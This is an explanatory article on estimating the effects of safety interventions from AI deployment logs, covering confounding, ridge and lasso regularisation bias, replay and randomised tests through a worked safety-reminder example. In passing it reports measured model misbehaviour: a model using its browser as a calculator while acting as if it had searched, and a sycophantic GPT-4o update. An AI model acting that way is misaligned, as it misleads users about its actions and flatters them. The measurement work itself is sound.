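# Shrunken control coefficients and biased treatment effects in AI evaluations: double selection and partialling out

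## A safety intervention in deployment logs: the estimation problem

Double selection and partialling out are statistical methods for estimating the effect of a treatment that was not randomly assigned. They are used when there are many background variables, sometimes more than there are observations, and ordinary regression becomes unreliable or breaks down. Suppose a company that runs a chatbot has applied a safety measure in some of its logged conversations and wants to know whether the measure changed the model's behaviour. The logs may hold hundreds or thousands of variables per conversation (topic, language, length, account history, classifier scores), and many of these could explain both why the measure was applied and how the model then behaved.

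Penalised regression handles so many variables by shrinking their coefficients towards zero. This distorts the estimated effect of the safety measure when the shrunken variables also predict which conversations received it, because part of their influence on the outcome is then attributed to the measure. The error can be large enough to reverse the sign of the estimate. Hahn, Carvalho and colleagues (2016), in *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation*, named the problem "regularization-induced confounding". Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, use the broader term regularisation bias. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017) warns of "extreme bias" even when the analyst has measured every relevant variable and specified the model correctly.

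### A reminder that goes mostly to risky conversations

Safety measures in deployed systems rarely reach conversations at random, because developers aim them at conversations where something looks wrong. According to Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the standing instructions for one of its models, the company may send the model reminders or warnings "when a classifier fires or another condition is met", including a cyber warning and an ethics reminder. The same document describes safeguards that redirect queries on some topics from a stronger model to Claude Opus 5, on average in less than 5% of sessions. Comparing the redirected sessions with all the others would mix differences in the requests with differences in how they were handled. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in model routing,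 where logs can make the larger model look worse if the router sends it the harder queries.

A small invented example shows the arithmetic. A developer adds a short safety reminder to some conversations. The treatment D equals 1 if a conversation received the reminder and 0 otherwise. The outcome Y equals 1 if the reply violates the safety policy. There is one control, a logged variable whose value precedes the reminder: X equals +1 for a risky conversation and −1 for any other. Half the conversations are risky. The reminder appears in 80% of the risky ones and 20% of the rest, and the probability of a violation is

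0.10 − 0.04 D + 0.05 X.

The true effect of the reminder is therefore a reduction of 4 percentage points, in both kinds of conversation. In 10,000 conversations that followed these probabilities exactly, the counts would be:

| | Reminder | No reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Risky (X = +1) | 440 violations in 4,000 (11%) | 150 violations in 1,000 (15%) |
| Not risky (X = −1) | 10 violations in 1,000 (1%) | 200 violations in 4,000 (5%) |
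| All | 450 violations in 5,000 (9%) | 350 violations in 5,000 (7%) |

The reminder cuts the violation rate by 4 percentage points in each kind of conversation. But in the bottom row, the rate is 9% with the reminder and 7% without it, so the reminder appears to increase violations by 2 points. This happens because four fifths of the conversations with a reminder are risky, compared with one fifth of those without, and the difference in risk outweighs the reminder's benefit. A developer who looked only at the bottom row would switch off a reminder that reduces violations.

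X is a confounder, a variable that affects both which conversations get the treatment and their outcomes. The probability of treatment given the controls is the propensity score. It is 0.8 for risky conversations and 0.2 for the others, or 0.5 + 0.3 X. The designers of a randomised experiment set the propensity score, but an analyst working from logs generally has to estimate it. Ahrens and colleagues call such a quantity a nuisance, because the analyst needs it only to estimate the effect. The 0.05 in front of X is also a nuisance, called a nuisance coefficient.

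The example makes estimation easier by assuming that the logs contain the only confounder. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) studies usage logs in which an unobserved user state affects both the choice of model and the outcome. Adjusting for logged variables does not generally remove such confounding.

### The omitted-variable formula

The false harm of 2 points follows from a formula that is much older than penalised regression. Take two regressions of Y, one on D alone and one on D and X together. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, call these the "short" and the "long" regression, and the difference between their treatment coefficients is the omitted-variable bias. With a single omitted control,

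short coefficient = long coefficient + (coefficient on X in the long regression) × Cov(D, X) / Var(D).

The short coefficient is Cov(D, Y) / Var(D). Under the model above, Cov(D, Y) equals −0.04 Var(D) + 0.05 Cov(D, X), and dividing by Var(D) gives the formula.

For the reminder, half the conversations are treated, so Var(D) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. X averages zero, so its covariance with D is the average of the product DX, which is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. The short regression therefore gives

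−0.04 + 0.05 × 0.3 / 0.25 = −0.04 + 0.06 = +0.02,

the same 2 points of false harm as in the table. The ratio 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.2 also has a direct reading. X averages +0.6 among conversations with the reminder and −0.6 among those without, and 1.2 is the gap.

Because the bias is a product, a control that strongly predicts violations causes no bias if it is equally common with and without the reminder. The reverse case is easier to overlook. *Approximate Residual Balancing* (2016) stresses that variables whose averages differ substantially between the treatment arms can cause large biases even when their coefficients in the outcome regression are small. These products add up across omitted controls. If thirty omitted controls each have a coefficient of only 0.002 and an average that differs by 0.2 between the arms in the same direction, they shift the estimate by 30 × 0.002 × 0.2 = 0.012, or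 1.2 points. That would hide almost a third of the reminder's benefit, though none of the thirty would look important on its own.

### Ordinary least squares with many controls

The obvious response is to put every control into the long regression. Ordinary least squares (OLS), the standard way to fit it, chooses the intercept a, the treatment coefficient θ and the control coefficients β₁, …, βₚ that minimise the sum of squared errors over all n conversations:

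Σᵢ (Yᵢ − a − θDᵢ − β₁Xᵢ₁ − … − βₚXᵢₚ)².

With the single control X and the 10,000 conversations in the table, OLS returns θ = −0.04, the true effect.

A real sample would not match the probabilities so neatly. The standard error measures the resulting uncertainty as the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated samples. For the long regression it is about 0.66 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, here from about −5.3 to −2.7 points. Coverage is how often such an interval contains the true effect over repeated samples, and it should be close to 95%. The raw comparison is more precise, with a standard error of 0.54 points and an interval from about +0.9 to +3.1, but its coverage is practically zero because the estimate is biased. A larger log would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

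OLS is a sound choice with one control or twenty, but it becomes unreliable when p, the number of controls, is no longer small relative to the sample size n. Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, bound the typical distance between the OLS prediction and the best linear prediction by a quantity proportional to √(p/n). They illustrate the problem with variables unrelated to the outcome. If p is a twentieth of n, OLS typically appears to explain about 5% of the outcome's variance. If p is half of n, the figure is about 50%, and if p equals n, the fit is perfect.

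Adding controls also makes the treatment coefficient less precise. OLS estimates it from the variation in D that the controls leave unexplained, and every additional control absorbs a little of that variation by chance. If the developer adds 9,000 pure-noise controls to the data on 10,000 conversations, only about a tenth of the usable variation remains. The standard error grows by a factor of roughly √10, to about 2.1 points, and the confidence interval around a perfectly accurate estimate of −4 includes zero. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) explains that once p exceeds n, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data with no error.

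Hahn and colleagues trace the analyst's dilemma back at least to the economist Edward Leamer, who in 1983 criticized researchers for picking a few controls by hand and proceeding as if the rest were irrelevant. The discarded controls can matter. The textbook by Chernozhukov and colleagues uses data on 9,212 toy cars on Amazon to estimate how price affects sales, with sales rank as a proxy for sales. The raw slope between the logarithms of the two has a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.050, suggesting that price hardly matters. Adjusting for 243 product subcategories by OLS barely changes the slope. With 11,546 controls, including brand and physical dimensions, a method built for high dimensions gives an interval from −0.10 to −0.029, so higher prices go with lower sales, as economic theory predicts. No experiment established the true figure, so the more plausible sign is only suggestive evidence.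 But OLS could not have produced a unique estimate with those controls, because they outnumber the cars.

### Ridge and lasso

Ridge and lasso make the regression workable by charging for large coefficients. Write RSS for the sum of squared errors that OLS minimises. With the penalty on the controls only,

ridge minimises RSS + λ (β₁² + … + βₚ²),

lasso minimises RSS + λ (|β₁| + … + |βₚ|).

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives OLS. Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation. They fit the regression on part of the data using several values of λ, predict the outcomes in the rest, and keep the value that predicts best.

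Ridge and lasso shrink coefficients differently. Suppose a control coded ±1 is uncorrelated with everything else in the regression and has an OLS coefficient of 0.05 in 10,000 conversations. Ridge multiplies the coefficient by n / (n + λ), so λ = 10,000 halves it to 0.025. Lasso subtracts λ / (2n) and stops at zero, so λ = 500 also gives 0.025 and λ = 1,000 removes the control. If the coefficient were only 0.002, lasso at λ = 500 would set it to exactly zero, whereas ridge at λ = 10,000 would keep half of it. Lasso therefore works better when a few variables have large effects, and ridge when many have small ones. Bayesian analysts get the same kind of shrinkage from a prior centred on zero. Hastie notes that a normal prior yields ridge, and a Laplace prior, which has more of its mass near zero and wider tails, corresponds to lasso.

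Shrinkage biases coefficients but makes them vary less from sample to sample. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes ridge as accepting a small amount of bias for a potentially substantial reduction in variance. In a simulation by Hastie with 100 observations and 54 variables, the OLS coefficients were unbiased but "wild", while suitably tuned ridge coefficients were much closer to the truth and predicted better. This trade-off is good for prediction, but the developer with the reminder wants to estimate one coefficient, θ, and cross-validation on the outcome does not show whether that estimate is right.

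### Shrinking a control, dropping it, and shrinking the treatment

"The regression was regularised" can describe three different operations, and they cause different errors in θ.

Dropping a control fixes its coefficient at zero, and the omitted-variable formula gives the resulting bias. Dropping X moves the estimate from −4 to +2 points. Shrinking the coefficient on X keeps X in the regression but adjusts for only part of its influence, so with θ unpenalised the estimate lands somewhere between −4 and +2. A reviewer therefore can't conclude that the regression has fully adjusted for X just because X is in the list of controls. Ridge shrinks coefficients without dropping any controls. Lasso drops some controls and shrinks the coefficients on the rest, so rerunning OLS with the controls it kept undoes the shrinkage but still omits the ones it dropped.

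Shrinking the treatment's own coefficient is a separate mistake. It is easy to make, because an analyst can pass D to a ridge or lasso routine along with the controls, and a routine that penalises every column will also penalise D. If the coefficient on X stays at its true value and a ridge penalty of λ = 2,500 applies only to θ, the estimated effect shrinks from −4 to −2 points. Such a penalty understates the effect without reversing its sign, though a strong enough lasso penalty sets the estimate to zero. Shrinking the controls' coefficients, by contrast, biases the estimate in the direction of the confounding, which for the reminder is towards zero and past it.

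Analysts can leave θ out of the penalty, as they routinely do with the intercept. For regressions with more variables than observations, *Algebraic and Statistical Properties of the Partially Regularized Ordinary Least Squares Interpolator* (2024) reports that regularising only some coefficients generally gives a significantly less biased treatment effect than regularising all of them. This removes the penalty on D, but the control coefficients are still shrunk. Hahn and colleagues shrank only the control coefficients in their simulations. In one simulation, with 1,000 observations and 51 candidate controls, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect 35% of the time, compared with 96% for OLS.

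## Checking whether the logs can answer the question

Frauen and colleagues put identifiability ahead of estimation from a finite sample, because no regression can recover an effect that the logs and stated assumptions do not determine. One of their examples is an evaluation scored only by a language-model judge that favours long replies, where judging more replies gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Shrinkage is an estimation problem, so an analyst should address it after checking identifiability.

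### Two outcomes for every conversation

Every conversation has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome if the reminder is present and Y(0) is the outcome if it is absent. The average treatment effect is the mean difference over all conversations,

E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

In the invented example, the violation rate would be 6% if every conversation had a reminder, the average of 11% and 1%. It would be 10% if none did, the average of 15% and 5%. The effect is 6 − 10 = −4 points. In the logs, the rates are 9% with the reminder and 7% without it, because the logs hold Y(1) only for conversations that had the reminder, most of them risky, and Y(0) only for the others.

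Frauen and colleagues use this notation throughout language model development. The treatment may be the model that a router picks for a query. Then E[Y(a)] is the average outcome if every query went to model a. The treatment may also be a piece of text, such as a prompt or a safety instruction. The reminder is a treatment of this second kind.

Unlike a medical researcher, who never sees both potential outcomes for one patient, a chatbot's developer can often see both by running the model twice, with and without the treatment. The developer should check whether this is possible before adjusting for anything.

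### Replay and randomised holdouts

To replay the logs, the developer draws a random sample of conversations, cuts each one off just before the reply, and generates one reply with the reminder and one without. Both versions have the same user, topic and history, so there is nothing to adjust for. Replaying 5,000 of the invented conversations both ways would give a standard error of about 0.53 points, compared with 0.66 points for the regression on 10,000 logged conversations, which also needs the right controls.

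*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a study of how messages between language-model agents affect safety, used this kind of paired design. The researchers froze 959 runs at a fixed point and continued each under five conditions, including the original message, no message, and a neutral text with the same number of words. A neutral text would also be a useful control for the reminder, since any added text might change a reply. For 192 of the frozen runs, the researchers also reran the original prompt twice, unchanged, to measure how much replies differ because of sampling alone.

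In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested how well replay matches reality, using about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments at OpenAI. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had a newer model write the next reply. Graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the team compared the predicted rates with production rates after release. The two correlated at 0.91 on a log scale. For GPT-5.4, the largest error was on a behaviour in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but production had 35.2, about 21 times as many.

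The largest errors came mostly from differences between the replay software and the production system. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In a comparison of replies with and without a reminder, these differences affect both replies, so the errors may partly cancel, though perhaps not if the reminder changes how the model uses its tools.

Tools are generally hard to replay because their results depend on files and services that have since changed. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. When they gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to services, a model-based judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, where 50% is chance. Without these resources, the rate was 11.6%.

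Replayed replies also have no user to respond to them. To learn whether people rephrase a request after a refusal, the developer has to vary the reminder in live traffic, ideally by switching it on or off at random in a small share of conversations. But small experiments are imprecise. With 1,000 invented conversations split evenly, the standard error is 1.7 points, and an interval centered on the true effect runs from −7.4 to −0.6. Matching the precision of the logs would take about 6,700 conversations. The experiment would also cause about 40 extra violations for every 1,000 conversations without the reminder.

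A randomised test shows effects only on the outcomes that someone measures. OpenAI ran A/B tests before releasing a GPT-4o update that turned out to be sycophantic, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. A shadow deployment, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) used for a safety classifier, has a different limitation. The classifier runs on production traffic without acting on it, so the developer learns how often it would fire but not what effect firing would have.

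### A safety change measured in production

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that an update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in challenging mental-health conversations and by about 80% in conversations showing emotional reliance on the chatbot. These figures are for production traffic, and the baseline was the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. OpenAI mentions no random assignment, so this looks like a before-and-after comparison.

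Such a comparison mixes the update's effect with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. OpenAI had also expanded access to crisis hotlines, rerouted some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. Rates can also change without deliberate intervention. Williams and colleagues found that the median misbehaviour category varied more within a single deployment than between one model and the next, although system prompts changed during the deployments and could explain some of that variation.

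A fall of 65% or 80% is harder to attribute to drift than a fall of 10%, and tests on fixed prompts also show a fall. On more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the share of non-compliant replies fell from 73% to 8%. But OpenAI built these test sets around cases that its models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. The size of the effect in production is therefore much less certain than its direction, which is well supported.

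OpenAI used internal tests rather than logs to evaluate a safeguard closer to the invented reminder. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In tests designed to resemble high-risk situations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. This approach avoids the confounding that would affect a comparison of real conversations with and without summaries, but the test conversations are not a sample of real ones.

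### Unconfoundedness

Sometimes neither replay nor an experiment is possible. The company may have retired the model, or the outcome may be something users did months ago. The analyst then has to rely on adjustment, which depends on two conditions.

Unconfoundedness means that, among conversations with the same controls, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes:

Y(1), Y(0) independent of D, given X.

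The invented example satisfies this, because the reminder depends only on X and chance. Suppose instead that the system also checks an account flag that the logs omit. Half of the risky conversations and half of the others come from flagged accounts. A flag raises the probability of a violation by 1 point and the probability of a reminder by 15 points, and its absence lowers them by the same amounts. The regression on D and X now gives about −3.1 points instead of −4, and no check of the logs would detect the error.

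The analyst cannot test the condition directly with the same logs because it involves outcomes that never happened, but a sensitivity analysis can estimate how strong an unlogged confounder would have to be to overturn the result. Developers have an advantage over most people who work with observational data because software usually decides which conversations get the reminder. They can read the code, list every input and check that the logs contain each one. No such list exists if a human reviewer makes the decision. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough even for routers.

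### Overlap and fixed thresholds

The second condition, overlap, requires treated and untreated conversations at every value of the controls:

0 < P(D = 1 | X) < 1.

Safety measures tend to violate this condition by design. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's router had been sending parts of conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. It said the router would now send them to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model. If a rule of this kind always fires in the conversations it targets, the logs contain no comparable conversations in which it didn't fire.

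In the extreme case, every risky conversation gets the reminder and no other conversation does. The logs then show a violation rate of 11% with the reminder and 5% without it. These rates fit a reminder that lowers violations by 4 points if the coefficient on X is 0.05, one that has no effect if the coefficient is 0.03, and one that raises violations by 6 points if the coefficient is zero. OLS therefore has no unique solution. Ridge and lasso do return one if the penalty applies only to the control. Because that penalty is smallest when the coefficient on X is zero, the software would report an effect of +6 points without any warning.

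A real risk score is continuous, and a system might add the reminder whenever the score reaches 0.7. The estimate from a regression that controls for the score then depends on the assumed shape of the relation between the score and violations. Leaving the score out brings back the confounding.

A regression discontinuity design can estimate the reminder's effect from such data. It compares conversations just below 0.7 with those just above, where the underlying risk is almost the same, and attributes the jump in violations to the reminder. This works only if violations would change smoothly with the score without the reminder, nothing else switches on at 0.7, such as a transfer to another model, and users can't steer their scores to one side of the threshold. The estimate applies to conversations near the threshold and provides little information about those that score 0.99, which the developer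 may care about most. The design also discards most of the data. If 200 of 10,000 conversations lie close enough to the threshold, with violation rates like the invented averages, the standard error is about 3.8 percentage points, nearly as large as the effect.

Adding some randomness to the rule is better, provided that the system logs the probability it used. In the invented example the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The analyst can divide each violation by the probability of the treatment that the conversation actually received:

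with the reminder: 440 / 0.8 + 10 / 0.2 = 600 violations per 10,000, or 6%,

without it: 150 / 0.2 + 200 / 0.8 = 1,000 violations per 10,000, or 10%.

The difference equals the true effect of −4 points, and the calculation never uses X. An unlogged account flag would not bias this estimate, because the logged probability would already reflect it.

*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) extends this idea to features of the content itself, such as a friendly tone. Chatbots and recommendation systems choose what to show partly at random, so each interaction is a small experiment. Athey and colleagues ask developers to log one item that the system could have shown but did not, along with its probability relative to the item shown. These two additions identify an effect even when unlogged traits influence both the user's preferences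 and the candidates that the system considered. The effect is that of friendly replies as the system actually writes them, including anything else that tends to accompany friendliness. Athey and colleagues also cite Narita and Yata's (2021) point that any known decision rule with a random or threshold component is an experiment, which covers both repairs.

The standard error grows as overlap weakens. If the reminder appears in 95% of risky conversations and 5% of others, the standard error in the invented example rises from 0.66 to about 1.2 points. At 99% and 1%, it is about 2.6 points, because only 50 risky conversations lack the reminder. Adding controls weakens overlap further, since together they may predict the reminder almost perfectly. Analysts usually check overlap by plotting estimated propensity scores, but a penalised model pulls those estimates towards the average, which can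 make a reminder added by a fixed rule look as if it was added at random. Reading the code that adds the reminder is a safer check.

### Controls recorded after the intervention

Logs also contain variables that arise after the reminder, and these do not belong among the controls. Athey and colleagues define a unit's characteristics as things that the treatment does not affect, which rules out reply length.

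Suppose that, in risky conversations, 75% of replies are long without the reminder and 55% are long with it. A fifth of long replies violate the policy and no short ones do. This reproduces the violation rates of 15% and 11%. An analyst who controls for length compares long replies with long replies, finds 20% in both groups, then finds 0% in both groups of short replies, and concludes that the reminder does nothing. In fact it works by making replies shorter, and the adjustment removed exactly that. (Leaderboards that control for length do so deliberately, because they want a comparison with length held fixed.)

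Controlling for what happens in later turns can also bias the estimate. Suppose we control for whether the user argued with the model afterwards. Without the reminder, mostly determined rule-breakers argue, but with it, some ordinary users also argue because the model refused a harmless request. Among conversations with an argument, the reminder group therefore has a larger share of ordinary users, which makes the reminder look better than it is. This happens even if the reminder was assigned at random.

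Penalised regression does not screen out variables measured after the reminder. Lasso will readily keep reply length and later complaints, since they may be among the best predictors of a violation. The analyst has to remove them by hand, using timestamps. This is awkward for conversations that never received a reminder, because they have no reminder time to use as a cutoff. One solution is to treat each user message as a separate observation and use only the information available to the system before it added or withheld the reminder.

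### Users who choose their own model

Timestamps and source code are of little help when the user assigns the treatment. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and also rate its summaries generously, and the logs rarely record such tastes. *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, by Jin and Syrgkanis, works out what can still be learned by combining three sources of data:

- a large log in which users chose their own models,
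- a small experiment that assigned models at random and recorded the outcomes,
- a simulator that reruns any candidate model on a stored context.

Their theorem states that the experiment and the simulator together identify how well each model would do. Write x for the context and m for the text that a model produces. The experiment supplies a scoring rule r(x, m), the average outcome when users in context x receive text m. The simulator supplies the texts that model a would write. The value of model a in context x is then

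q(x, a) = average of r(x, M) over texts M that the simulator draws from model a.

Averaging over contexts gives the model's overall value. The formula does not use the log. Even for the same text, ratings in the log come from people who chose that model, so they may differ from the ratings of people who received it by chance. The log can reduce the estimation error once the other two sources have identified the answer, but it cannot replace either of them.

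The theorem assumes that the simulator behaves like the deployed model and produces texts of a kind that also occurred in the experiment. It also assumes that users judge a given text the same way in all settings, and that the experiment covers the same population of contexts as the question. The most restrictive assumption is that a user's hidden state affects the model's output only through the logged context. This is plausible for a single reply but generally fails over several rounds, as the paper acknowledges.

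For the reminder, the theorem suggests that replay is enough without an experiment, because whether a reply violates the policy depends on its text, and a grader can apply the same rule to any text. An experiment is necessary when the outcome is a user's reaction.

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six families of estimators that differ in how they use the log. In one benchmark, 20 systems summarised 48 difficult news articles, and a language model scored the results for four types of reader. The outputs were real, but they simulated the log and the experiment by resampling those outputs. They measured regret, the score lost by recommending the wrong system for an article, in 48 settings that differed in the amount of data, degree of confounding and scoring rule.

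| Estimator | Use of the log | Average rank | Regret above the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Pools log and experiment, with a weight tuned on the experiment | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| OBS-Only | Uses logged outcomes alone | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | None | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | Starts from the log's predictions and corrects them with the experiment | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| CVCI-Residual | Starts from the log's predictions and pools both sources to fit the errors | 4.40 | 24.0% |
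| Representation-EXP | Learns a compact description of the texts, then fits outcomes on the experiment | 5.62 | 77.6% |

Whether the log helped depended on the size of the experiment. Under one of the scoring rules, with 2,000 logged outcomes and only 20 randomised ones, the pooled method had a regret of 0.0128, compared with 0.0170 for the experiment alone. With 200 randomised outcomes, the experiment alone did slightly better than the pooled method, with a regret of 0.0121.

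The confounded log came second by itself, but some of the settings had no confounding, and regret only measures whether a method recommends good systems. An analyst of a safety measure wants to estimate the size of an effect, and the order changed on that task. With 20,000 logged outcomes, the typical error in a system's average score was 2.0 points out of 100 for Representation-EXP, which had come last in the table. It was 4.8 for both CVCI and OBS-Only and 8.4 for EXP-Only. An error of 4.8 points would obscure an effect the size of the reminder's.

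The second benchmark used candidate fixes for real software bugs, and the ranking of methods depended on how success was defined. Representation-EXP was among the best when the score depended mainly on the size and focus of a fix. When more than about a quarter of the adjustable weight was on whether the fix worked, methods that learned from logged outcomes had lower regret, although most gaps between the top two methods were tiny. Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming deployment decisions with a live randomised test, which seems right because no family of methods was best in every setting.

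### Conversations with several turns

Frauen and colleagues list the repeated case as an open problem. When an agent retrieves documents, calls tools and then answers, each action affects its next input, so confounding changes over time. They also leave open how to identify the effects of texts that appear only in a narrow set of contexts, or whose use depends on something unlogged. Both problems are likely for safety instructions that a classifier triggers.

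The same difficulty arises when the reminder can appear twice. A reminder at the third message may change what the user writes next, and therefore the risk score at the fifth message. That score is a confounder for the second reminder and a consequence of the first, so an ordinary regression gives biased estimates whether or not it includes the score. The simplest solution is to estimate only the effect of the first reminder in a conversation on the next reply, using controls that the system recorded before adding the reminder.

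## How shrinking control coefficients biases the estimated effect

Even if the logs pass these checks, ridge regression can estimate the effect incorrectly. In the invented example, OLS recovers the true effect of −4 points, but ridge does not, even if it includes X and doesn't penalize the treatment coefficient.

### One control and an unpenalised treatment

Write β for the true coefficient on X and b for the estimate after shrinkage. Since θ carries no penalty, the regression sets it to whatever fits best given b. This is the same as subtracting bX from the outcome and regressing the remainder on D alone:

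estimated effect = Cov(D, Y − bX) / Var(D).

Under the true model, Y − bX equals a constant plus θD plus (β − b)X plus noise unrelated to D. Substituting this gives, apart from sampling noise,

estimated effect = true effect + (β − b) × Cov(D, X) / Var(D).

This is the omitted-variable formula with β − b in place of β, so dropping the control is the special case b = 0. Ridge, lasso, a Bayesian prior or any other method causes the same bias if it produces the same b.

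How far ridge shrinks b depends on how much X varies once D is held fixed. X has a variance of 1 overall. The gap of 1.2 between its averages with and without the reminder accounts for 0.36 of that variance and leaves 0.64 within each group. If k = λ/n is the penalty per conversation, ridge multiplies the coefficient by

0.64 / (0.64 + k).

A penalty of λ = 6,400 is therefore enough to halve the coefficient on X, while halving the coefficient on a control unrelated to the treatment takes λ = 10,000. Ridge shrinks a confounder more than an equally strong control that causes no confounding.

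| Penalty k (λ for 10,000 conversations) | Coefficient on X | Estimated effect, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (OLS) | 0.050 | −4.0 | −5.3 to −2.7 |
| 0.16 (1,600) | 0.040 | −2.8 | −4.0 to −1.6 |
| 0.64 (6,400) | 0.025 | −1.0 | −2.1 to +0.1 |
| 1.28 (12,800) | 0.017 | 0.0 | −1.1 to +1.1 |
| No limit (X dropped) | 0 | +2.0 | +0.9 to +3.1 |

Shrinking the coefficient by a fifth lowers the estimated benefit of the reminder by 1.2 points, and shrinking it by two thirds eliminates the estimated benefit. Coverage falls faster than the estimate. At k = 0.16 the bias is almost two standard errors, so the interval contains the true effect only about half the time, and at k = 0.64 it almost never does. The intervals also get narrower as the penalty rises, which makes the less accurate estimates look more precise.

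With one control, the ridge estimate is a weighted average of the adjusted and raw estimates. At k = 0.16, it is 80% of the adjusted estimate (−4) plus 20% of the raw estimate (+2), or −2.8.

### The ridge formula with many controls

Hahn and colleagues derived the bias for any number of controls with the penalty set to 1. DiTraglia and Liu (2025), in *Bayesian Double Machine Learning for Causal Inference*, extended the result to any penalty. For a ridge regression with an unpenalised treatment, it can be written as

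bias = ρ′ · λ(R + λI)⁻¹ · β.

Here ρ and β are lists with one entry per control, and the prime means that the formula multiplies the lists together and adds up the products. Reading from left to right:

- ρ holds the slopes from regressing each control on the treatment, which for the reminder are gaps between group averages, such as the 1.2 for X.
- λ(R + λI)⁻¹ is the share of the coefficients that the penalty removes. R is a matrix that records how much the controls vary, separately and together, after subtracting what the treatment predicts, and I is the identity matrix. With X alone, R is 6,400 and the share is λ / (6,400 + λ).
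- β holds the true coefficients on the controls.

(The version in Hahn and colleagues has a minus sign in front. DiTraglia and Liu note that the original contains a minor error, and the positive sign is the one that matches the reminder, whose estimate ridge moves up from −4.)

The bias does not depend on the true effect θ. If the reminder did nothing, a penalty of 6,400 would still add 3 points to the estimate, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the reminder causes violations. Smaller effects are therefore distorted more in proportion to their size.

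The bias depends on every control's true coefficient, which nobody knows. This is why *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* objects more to the analyst's inability to control the bias than to the bias itself.

With several controls, the penalised estimate can fall outside the range between the raw and fully adjusted estimates. Suppose one control has a coefficient of 0.05 and an average 0.6 higher with the reminder, while another has a coefficient of −0.03 and an average 1.0 higher. Omitting both adds 3 points and subtracts 3 points, so the raw and fully adjusted estimates both equal the true effect of −4 points. If a penalty pulls each coefficient 0.02 towards zero, the remaining bias is 0.02 × 0.6 − 0.02 × 1.0 = −0.008. The penalised estimate is then −4.8 points, which exaggerates the benefit by a fifth. Comparing the penalised estimate with the raw one is therefore not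 a reliable check for this bias.

### Why a penalty tuned for prediction can be harmful

Cross-validation picks the penalty with the smallest prediction error, and a badly biased θ barely changes that error. In the invented data, the mean squared error of the OLS predictions is about 0.0719, nearly all of it due to chance. Halving the coefficient on X raises the error by just over half a percent, to 0.0723, but reduces the reminder's estimated effect by three quarters.

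The error rises so little partly because θ changes. If θ stayed at −0.04, halving b would add 0.000625 to the error. Moving θ to −0.01 cuts that increase to 0.0004, because a conversation with a reminder is probably a risky one, so D can make up for some of the predictive power lost by shrinking b. With b halved, moving θ therefore improves the predictions even though it biases the estimated effect. Hahn and colleagues describe the same substitution, noting that when confounding is strong, overstating the treatment effect and shrinking the control coefficients can fit the data almost as well as the true values.

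If X were the only control, choosing the penalty by cross-validation would cause little bias. The best penalty for prediction would be about λ = 30, which biases the estimated effect by 0.03 points. The bias grows when the same penalty also applies to many useless controls. Suppose the developer adds 99 logged variables, each coded ±1 and unrelated to everything else. Shrinking their coefficients improves the predictions, so the best penalty rises to about 2,500. That penalty also shrinks the coefficient on X by 28%, and the estimated effect becomes about −2.3 points. The prediction error is about 0.2% lower than with OLS.

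With 10,000 conversations and 999 useless controls, the best penalty is around 60,000. It shrinks the coefficient on X by about nine tenths and moves the estimated effect to roughly +1.4 points. OLS with the same 1,000 controls would still be centred on −4, with a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the analyst would be better off without the penalty.

DiTraglia and Liu explain the failure using a Bayesian interpretation of the penalty, in which λ is the variance of the noise divided by the prior variance of the control coefficients. λ therefore reflects how large those coefficients are likely to be, but not how strongly the controls predict the treatment. The bias depends on both, so a penalty that is sensible for predicting the outcome can be far too strong for estimating the effect.

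The ridge prior also implicitly assumes that there is little confounding. Each control has one coefficient for its effect on the treatment and another for its effect on the outcome. If the prior draws the two sets independently around zero, the products of each control's two coefficients mostly cancel when summed, so the total confounding is close to zero. The more controls there are, the more firmly the prior rules out confounding. An analyst who believed this would have no reason to adjust for the controls.

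### Reminders that follow predicted risk

Safety measures make the bias worse because they target cases where a bad outcome is likely. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* uses the term "targeted selection" for treatment that depends on a prediction of what the outcome would be without treatment. Its example is a doctor who gives a drug to the patients most likely to do badly. A classifier that adds a reminder to conversations likely to end in a violation is also using targeted selection.

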